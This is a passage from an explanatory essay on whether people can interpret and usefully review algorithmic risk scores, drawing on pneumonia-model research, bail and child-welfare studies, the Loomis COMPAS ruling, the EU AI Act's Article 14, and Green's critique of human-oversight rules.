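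The 28.7% figure may overstate the problem, because people taking a test expect most questions to have answers. But the questions that couldn't be answered from the chart included how the score would change if one factor changed, which is close to what a judge needs to know when a fact in the file turns out to be wrong. Even after the best preparation, people failed to recognize about a third of the unanswerable questions.

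### Ways to show interactions

One solution is to build a model with only a few interactions and draw each of them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) did this to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using 46 factors and the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve for each factor, plus coloured maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of factors.

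The map for age and cancer shows an interaction. The risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults, probably because some of them have had cancer since childhood. The curves also prevent one of the mistakes that Xuan and colleagues found, because a doctor can see how the risk changes at higher and lower values of a factor.

Adding the ten pairs raised the model's AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858, but the age and cancer map could matter a great deal for a young patient with cancer.

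The approach is harder to use with larger models. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, uses 3,956 factors and has 4,456 curves and maps. They illustrated it by showing the six largest contributions for each of three patients. A doctor would then see another contribution chart, although each bar would be a point on a curve. The paper also reports no experiment on whether doctors read the curves and maps correctly.

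A second solution is to calculate interactions from a finished model. For two factors, a Shapley interaction value is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For model A this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Model B gets 0 and model C gets −1, so the value distinguishes three models that have identical bars.

But interaction values can also be ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) shows this with an example that compares people with the average of a population. Suppose half of the population has each of two factors, independently. In the first case, the model flags anyone with at least one factor, and the person has both. In the second, the model flags only people with both factors, and the person has only the first. The interaction value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 in the first case and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 in the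 second. The values are the same even though either factor can replace the other in the first case, while in the second the missing factor prevents the one that is present from having any effect.

Oh therefore proposes labels that describe how each factor acts in a particular case. They depend on a factor's standalone effect, when the other facts come from someone else in the data, and its effect in context, when the other facts are the person's own. With zero as the baseline, the earlier models give these results:

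| Model | Standalone effect | Effect in context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both factors required | 0 | 1 | Amplified |
| B: 0.5 for each factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Standalone |
| C: either factor is enough | 1 | 0 | Redundant |

The other three labels are "gated", "reversed" and "inactive". A factor is gated if the person's other facts weaken or switch off its effect without replacing it, reversed if they change its direction, and inactive if it has no relevant effect either way. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, smoking raised the predicted cost by about $18,800 on its own. On average, the other facts added about $7,200 to this effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 from it for other smokers.

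In four datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of factors with nearly equal Shapley values received different labels, so the problem with models A and B is not limited to invented examples. However, these figures cover only the roughly one quarter of labels that were clear enough to compare, and they come from random forests, which can contain many interactions. An additive model would produce no such differences on its own scale.

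Oh tested the labels on models trained on data with known rules. The labels were correct at least 97% of the time for standalone, amplified and reversed factors, but only about 75% of the time for redundant and gated ones. A judge who knew that a missed court date was "redundant" could infer that deleting it would barely change the score. But Oh did no user study, so we don't know whether people would understand the labels or make better decisions with them.

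Even specialists can find interactions hard to see in a visual display. In *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), two visualisation experts and a meteorologist thought aloud while using a tool that combines three kinds of contribution values with rules taken from the model. The model classified events in which a weather model and cloud observations agreed or disagreed. All three participants could identify the factors behind its predictions, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The researchers attribute this uncertainty to interactions between factors. The meteorologist, who knew the subject best but had less experience with explanation methods, also had trouble relating the rules to the contributions. Three people are too few to show how common these difficulties are.

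### Asthma and pneumonia

Despite these problems, people have found at least one dangerous mistake by inspecting the effects of single factors. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, one method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

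The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk of death.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account, the researchers questioned the asthma rule first and then asked doctors, who explained it. People often say instead that doctors spotted the mistake. The actual order suggests that noticing the problem took only common knowledge about asthma, while understanding it took knowledge of how hospitals treat patients.

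The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns would remain. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

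The 2015 model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) lists heart disease and an obstructed airway as further examples, and notes that such a model would be good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Insurers presumably want to predict outcomes under the usual care, whereas doctors are deciding what care to give.

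The asthma error was easy to see because asthma had its own term and the effect was in the wrong direction. Nobody had to consider the other 45 factors or how they combined. A contribution chart for a patient with asthma would probably have shown the error too, provided the asthma bar was long enough to appear.

Such a check could easily miss an error within an interaction. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the log-odds of 90% of patients with asthma, but subtracts 1.5 from the other 10%, who are young and have a normal heart rate. The average effect of asthma is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5 = +0.12, which looks reasonable. Someone checking the effect of asthma alone would approve the model, although it greatly underestimates the risk for one in ten patients with asthma.

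Checking for effects in the wrong direction also produces false alarms. A negative weight can be a sensible correction for redundancy, as with rooms in the apartment model and anxiety in the psychosis formula. The effect of missing data can look just as strange. Caruana and colleagues' model lowers the predicted risk for patients with no recorded result from a common kidney test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who seem well. The missing dates of birth in Colorado might have a similar explanation or might be a flaw in the model, and a screener with a few minutes per case is unlikely to find out which.

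The pneumonia researchers had time to investigate the error and could change the model itself. Correcting one weight fixed it for every future patient, whereas a doctor reviewing individual scores would have had to notice the error each time a patient with asthma arrived.

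## Judges and child-welfare screeners who are given a score

Unlike the pneumonia researchers, judges and call screeners can't change the model they are given. Several studies have examined what they do with real scores. Many concern the Public Safety Assessment, which judges see at a defendant's first hearing, when they decide whether to release the defendant before trial.

### Scoring one defendant

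The assessment predicts three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Its nine factors are age, a current violent charge, another pending charge, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older missed court dates, and an earlier jail or prison sentence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor, so anyone can work out a score by hand.

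Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for stealing a car while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one court date last year and has never received a jail sentence.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | |
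| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

Each court system then writes its own grid to turn the scores into a recommendation, according to the same organisation's *How the PSA Works*. In the grid for Tuolumne County, California (2024), this defendant gets release level 3 of 4, which means court reminders, monthly checks of his criminal record and a monthly check-in. According to the grid, 73% of people with his missed-court score appear in court and 55% of people with his new-arrest score avoid arrest, though the county took these figures from the tool's development sites.

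Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the same scores would mean a phone call and a meeting every other week. The points are the same everywhere, but local policy determines the recommendation. The two places differ more if he has also served a jail sentence, which raises his new-arrest score to 6. Tuolumne then recommends release at level 4, while New Jersey recommends no release if the law allows detention for his charge.

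Changing one fact at a time has these effects in Tuolumne:

| Change | Missed-court score | New-arrest score | Release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| He is 23 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| No other charge is pending | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| He never missed a court date | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| He missed two recent court dates | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| He has served a jail sentence | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Each score is a sum of points, but the two scores interact in determining the release level. Moving from 4 to 5 on the new-arrest scale raises the level for someone with a missed-court score of 4, but not for someone with a missed-court score of 5. A judge can still read this interaction directly from the grid.

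### Eight judges and the changes that never happened

The last table is a set of counterfactual explanations. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested how judges respond to them. They interviewed eight sitting judges from two US states, who had an average of 16 years on the bench and all already used the assessment in court. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud as they made decisions about invented defendants, who were based on real cases from Iowa. After each decision, the judges saw which single changes to the defendant would make the recommendation stricter or milder, and could revise their decision.

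At first, all eight judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. One, shown what would happen with one missed court date instead of two, asked whether the defendant had now missed only one. Several didn't know which version of the defendant to decide on, because some changes led to a stricter recommendation and others to a milder one. Others wanted to know what the hypothetical pending charge was for, although the assessment counts every pending charge alike.

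Once the researchers had cleared this up, the judges disregarded the explanations, which changed none of their decisions. One reasoned that the defendant was "the same person he was to begin with". After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how a judge might use a counterfactual. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but they used them no more than the first four had.

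Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training leads judges to misread the counterfactual explanations. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have come to harm if the defendant had acted differently, which is a question about the defendant's conduct. A counterfactual about his criminal record is a question about the model, but to a judge it sounds like a description of some other defendant. Secrecy can't be the cause, because the points are public, and the number of factors can't be either, because each explanation changed only one.

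Disregarding the explanations is easier to defend than misreading them. If every fact on the sheet is right, learning that a 23-year-old would have got level 2 does not lower the 22-year-old's risk. Counterfactuals are more useful when a fact is in doubt, as one judge recognized. If an old missed court date had changed the recommendation, that judge might ask in court what had happened at the time, and would question the tool itself if one small change moved its recommendation by several levels. The judges had little chance to do either because they were working from a file on a screen, with no lawyers to ask.

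Another judge's remark is more worrying, because the judge used the tool regularly and the score was about the simplest it can produce. A defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history had a new-arrest score of 2, and the judge objected that the defendant had only one charge. The current charge doesn't count towards this score, and the 2 came entirely from the defendant's age.

When describing how they normally use the assessment, most of the judges said they looked first at the charge and the defendant's record. One never looked at the recommendations in court and considered the tool invalid for domestic violence. Another had been asked to follow the recommendations so that evaluators could measure their effect, although the official guidance leaves the decision to judges. A third accepted the recommendation when the scores were very low or very high, but went back to the individual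 factors when the scores were in the middle, which risks counting those factors twice.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is better suited than eight interviews to establishing how a score affects decisions in court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail.

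Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. With the printout, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time. But it also matched 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen the recommendation. The printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, which looks like the figure for cases without the printout.)

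| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, without the printout | Judge decided otherwise, with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |

Even with the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was almost the same in both groups, 25% without the printout and 26% with it.

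Missing outcomes make errors harder to measure, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would be arrested again if released on a signature bond, so if fewer of these people get one in one group, more of them must have faced cash bail there. Researchers can therefore tell which group had more errors, but not the total number of errors. In Imai and colleagues' data, 211 of the 943 defendants without a printout got a signature bond and were arrested again, compared with 202 of the 948 with one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests.

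The judge may have reviewed the recommendations well despite this null result, because the recommendations were less accurate than the judge's own decisions, as the comparison of judges with algorithms showed. Following all of them would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, many of whom would have stayed out of trouble without it. Whether that is worse than what the judge did depends partly on how much a needless cash bail matters compared with a missed court date or an arrest. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable only if one needless bail counts for at least 1.6 times as much as one missed date. For violent arrests, they were preferable even if a needless bail counts for about a third as much as an arrest.

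However, the researchers found no sign that the printout made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. They also searched for the best rule for when to show it. For new arrests, their rule would have lowered the error rate by only one percentage point, showing the printout only when the scores were high and the defendant had a violence flag.

### Which overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, they add that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so that 10% is only about six people.

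To find out what these few did differently, the researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, understandably, since someone who lives far away seems less likely to come back, but such an address barely predicted misconduct.

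Both groups used information beyond the algorithm's prediction, and neither needed to know its formula. The successful judges seem to have had a better idea of which extra facts matter.

Some overrides have little to do with risk. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, and Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, employment and marital status were linked to more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants got longer ones. Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine* that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. If judges thought that young people deserved lighter punishment, understanding the score better would not have changed their minds. Better understanding would not necessarily have removed the racial disparity either.

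Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, imprisonment would have fallen but reoffending would have risen slightly. The tool's influence on judges shrank over time, so they don't seem to have come to rely on it.

A recommendation can also affect a decision without changing what the judge believes about the risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without a recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, presumably because a judge who followed the official advice has less to fear if a released defendant commits a crime.

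Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool, mainly because of how the courts had introduced it and what it displayed. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, but after years of protest the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the result. They now see "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is typical. A judge who sees "Additional Information" can't tell whether the tool rates the defendant's risk as low or high, so there is hardly anything to review.

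Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes. In Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The pattern was the same when people used a model to predict apartment prices. The risk assessments reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. Yet Yacoby and colleagues describe experiments by Green and Chen in which participants were more willing to raise their estimates in response to the algorithm when the defendant was Black. In another experiment, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

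### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Most of this evidence suggests that human review is a weak safeguard, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced evidence to the contrary. In August 2016, the county began showing its child-welfare call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models calculate scores from the county's records. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child on the call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the case is a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's agreement to close it without an investigation.

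For a time, the software that looked up the records wrongly returned zeros for some facts. A family with a long history of reports could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, so the researchers could check whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

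Screeners paid attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

| Displayed score | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | Same or lower | About 30% |
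| Mandatory screen-in | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in | Not a mandatory screen-in | 57% |

When the tool understated the risk, screeners were about twice as likely to investigate as in other cases with similar displayed scores. Even when a high-risk child's removal score was more than 12 points too low, screeners investigated about as often as when the tool had flagged the case correctly. The visits that followed suggest that screeners were right to investigate. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the rest.

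Screeners were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated fewer of the families whose scores were too high at the top of the scale, but in the lower ranges an inflated score made little difference to their decisions. They rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory screen-ins, but also less than 34% of the correct ones. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, since the county expected screeners to consider other factors too, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

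### How screeners corrected a model they could not see into

The screeners could not tell how the model combined its factors, because they saw only a single number, without weights or a list of the facts behind it. But they had heard the call and could find the correct entries in the county's records. They also knew how to read a file, because they had done the job without a score until 2016.

They may not even have noticed that a score was wrong. Suppose two calls both get a score of 12. One family has three earlier investigations, which the software has turned into zeros, and the other has no history. A screener who reads both files and gives the score only some weight will investigate the first family more often. She corrects the mistake without knowing about it, and would do so whatever formula the model used.

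De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the fault if the display had listed the facts behind each score, as the contribution charts in Colorado do. They also consider that screeners might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

If screeners investigated high-risk cases equally often whatever score they saw, the displayed score can't explain why they investigated more of these cases after the tool was introduced. Perhaps having a score at all made them take the records more seriously. Or the displayed score may have had a modest effect, but too few cases had badly wrong scores to reveal it.

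### Does reviewing a score require understanding it?

The Allegheny episode shows that when a model's data contain mistakes, people who don't understand how it combines hundreds of facts can still make better decisions than its output would suggest, as long as they have the correct facts and some skill in judging them. Not understanding how the factors combine therefore doesn't always prevent people from reviewing the output.

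But the episode shows only how screeners respond to scores computed from wrong data, because the "correct" score was the same model's output with the right data. If the model had given a factor a bad weight or missed an interaction, both the displayed score and the "correct" one would have been wrong, and the comparison would have counted a screener who followed them as right. The apartment experiments are more relevant to mistakes of that kind. In those experiments, people stayed too close to an inflated price even when they could see the formula.

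The screeners were also acting more as second forecasters than as inspectors of the model, which can make decisions worse when the model is right. Suppose a fault corrupts 20 scores in 1,000 and a screener's own judgement corrects 10 of those decisions. If her overrides in the other 980 cases cause a net increase of more than 10 wrong decisions, the county would have made fewer mistakes by following every score, including the faulty ones. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most bail judges would do more harm than good by overriding scores in this way, unless serious faults were common. Nobody has calculated the net effect of overrides in Allegheny County.

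A reviewer who finds a wrong fact can avoid this problem by having the score recalculated. If the 22-year-old's missed court date belongs to another man, a clerk can remove two points from one scale and one from the other, which lowers him to level 2. The judge corrects the fact, but the tool still combines the factors. The Allegheny screeners couldn't do this because they didn't know the software had misread the records.

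The argument against human review is stronger for facts that the tool leaves out, which the judge has to weigh herself. But most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied probably lacked knowledge of how such facts relate to risk, rather than knowledge of the algorithm. A judge who knew the formula perfectly would still have to find out whether defendants from other states miss more court dates, and she couldn't learn this from a formula that leaves out addresses.

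People may also rely less on their own judgement once they are used to having a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would catch the same errors.

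## Laws that count on a human who can interpret the output

Laws and court rulings often let agencies use a risk score as long as a person reviews it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that this oversight works. Wisconsin's highest court and the European Union have described the reviewer's task in enough detail to compare it with what people can do.

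### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, though the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

The judge received a report on Loomis's background that included his COMPAS scores. A chart with three bars showed a high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as a reason for the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in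 prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness added that judges didn't know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

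In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had received a list of 21 questions and answers about his record and could have pointed out mistakes in it or argued that other facts made the scores wrong. The court held that a judge who weighs the score alongside other factors still gives an individual sentence. It also found that including sex makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

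The court did set limits. A judge may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It also can't be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and any background report with COMPAS scores must include these warnings:

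- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

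### What a judge would have to know

The warnings give judges a reason to be careful but no guidance on how far to adjust a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders can't tell from this whether a Black defendant's 8 should count as a 7 or a 5. The court also noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool's score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score doesn't reflect. The staff still have to identify those cases, and most of the bail judges that Angelova and her colleagues studied did no better than chance at a similar task.

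Finding independent support for a sentence is hard because the other factors may already be in the score. The sentencing judge later explained that the scores had reinforced what Loomis's history suggested. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, according to the developer's guide that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited. The 21 answers recorded 12 arrests, at least five returns to custody while on parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation. The judge had listed much of this same history as a separate reason for ruling out probation.

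The agreement between the scores and the judge's own view was therefore weak confirmation. The judge couldn't tell how weak without knowing how much the scores depended on other factors, such as substance abuse, and the company did not disclose those weights. The judge also remarked that the tool showed high risk "in all areas", but the three bars probably overlap in what they measure, so they may amount to little more than one finding. Redundant factors make this kind of double counting easy, and a judge can't correct for it without some idea of how the score combines its factors.

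The ruling also depends on the sentencing judge's self-insight. The judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this as a sign that the scores had not determined it. The judge may be right, but many of the English magistrates in Dhami's study seem to have misjudged which facts decided their cases, and this judge was answering a challenge to a sentence already given. A randomized trial like the one in Dane County can show how much a score changes decisions on average, but not whether it changed a particular sentence.

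Green finds the reasoning circular. There is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway, since scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them. This is a fair criticism of how the court defended Loomis's sentence, but less fair of the ruling as a whole, which lets scores influence some decisions, such as helping a judge to set the conditions of supervision or to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Using scores for diversion is hard to reconcile with the rule that they may not determine who goes to prison.

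Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. They had also refused to let its developer submit a brief. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. A tool whose point values are public, such as the Public Safety Assessment, would make that easier, although some judges who regularly use it still misunderstand it.

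### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, including some in credit, employment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
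- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- "correctly interpret" the output, using the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system.

The Act leaves open what counts as a correct interpretation. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Suppose an overseer sees the Broward model's score of 73%. On the least demanding reading, she needs to know that about 73 of every 100 such defendants will face a new charge within two years, and that a charge is not proof of a crime. She can know this without knowing how the factors combine. On a more demanding reading, she should also be able to explain why this defendant got 73% and what would change it.

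Interpretation tools don't guarantee the second kind of understanding. If a developer supplies a contribution chart, an overseer could still misread it in the ways Xuan and colleagues found, without either of them noticing.

Article 14 requires only awareness of over-reliance. Green cites research in which people kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which may be the more common one among judges.

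These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced one in July. The new date for most high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists law enforcement, employment and education among these uses. Systems used as safety components in products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

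### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people seriously affected by a fully automated decision can usually contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that information must contain.

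A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled that she had not received enough information, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more.

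An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a full year.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see.

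The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For a short formula, this may be less informative than the formula itself. Suppose a court treats anyone with a risk above 40% as high-risk, and a defendant has all three factors in the Broward table. Removing any one factor lowers his risk from 73% to 50%, so he remains high-risk. If he is told only about single changes, he will learn that none of the three factors made a difference. Yet removing any two would lower his risk to 27%. The threshold causes this problem, even though the score is strictly additive.

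The eight American judges who saw counterfactuals mistook them for real changes to the defendant. Applicants like CK may find them easier to use, because they know their own circumstances best and have an obvious reason to ask what would have led to a different answer. The ruling in effect leaves part of the checking to them.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that most such rules rest on a false assumption about what people can do. Of the 41 policies he examines, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve the output without really considering it. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, as the Loomis ruling does. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it.

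He finds little evidence that any of this improves decisions. People who are free to override algorithms usually do so in harmful ways, and explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. Overseeing an algorithm is also harder than the work staff did before, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to notice when the algorithms are wrong.

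The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. The judge in Dane County did better than the tool's recommendations, and Green himself acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners succeeded. Still, neither case shows that a typical reviewer can find flaws in a model's formula.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame to users when the tools fail. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

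He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the human's role would depend on how much the decision requires individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is one that has passed rigorous tests and is open to inspection.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
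|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm if research shows a benefit |

Sentencing with COMPAS would probably fall under "only people", because sentencing has aims other than preventing crime and the COMPAS formula is secret. A bail decision might come close to the opposite corner if it depends only on the risk of missing court and is made with a public points table.

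If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how they perform together before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency would also have to publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for the approval requirement is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

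Testing a tool in advance has limits, because judges may decide invented cases differently from real ones, as they did in San Diego. A laboratory test could therefore lead to approving a tool that works badly in practice or rejecting one that works well. A randomized trial in real cases would be more reliable, but the court would have to start using the tool to run it. One compromise would be to approve the tool for a limited period and share of cases, and to require a new decision once the results are in.

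### What a reviewer can do without understanding the model

Even if Green is right about accuracy, there are other reasons to involve a person, such as correcting wrong data. Loomis could check his 21 answers, and the Court of Justice notes that CK's right to check her data is separate from her right to an explanation. Neither has to know the formula to notice an arrest or a debt that belongs to someone else. An official can then confirm the mistake and have the score recalculated. Such mistakes may be common in a questionnaire as long as COMPAS's.

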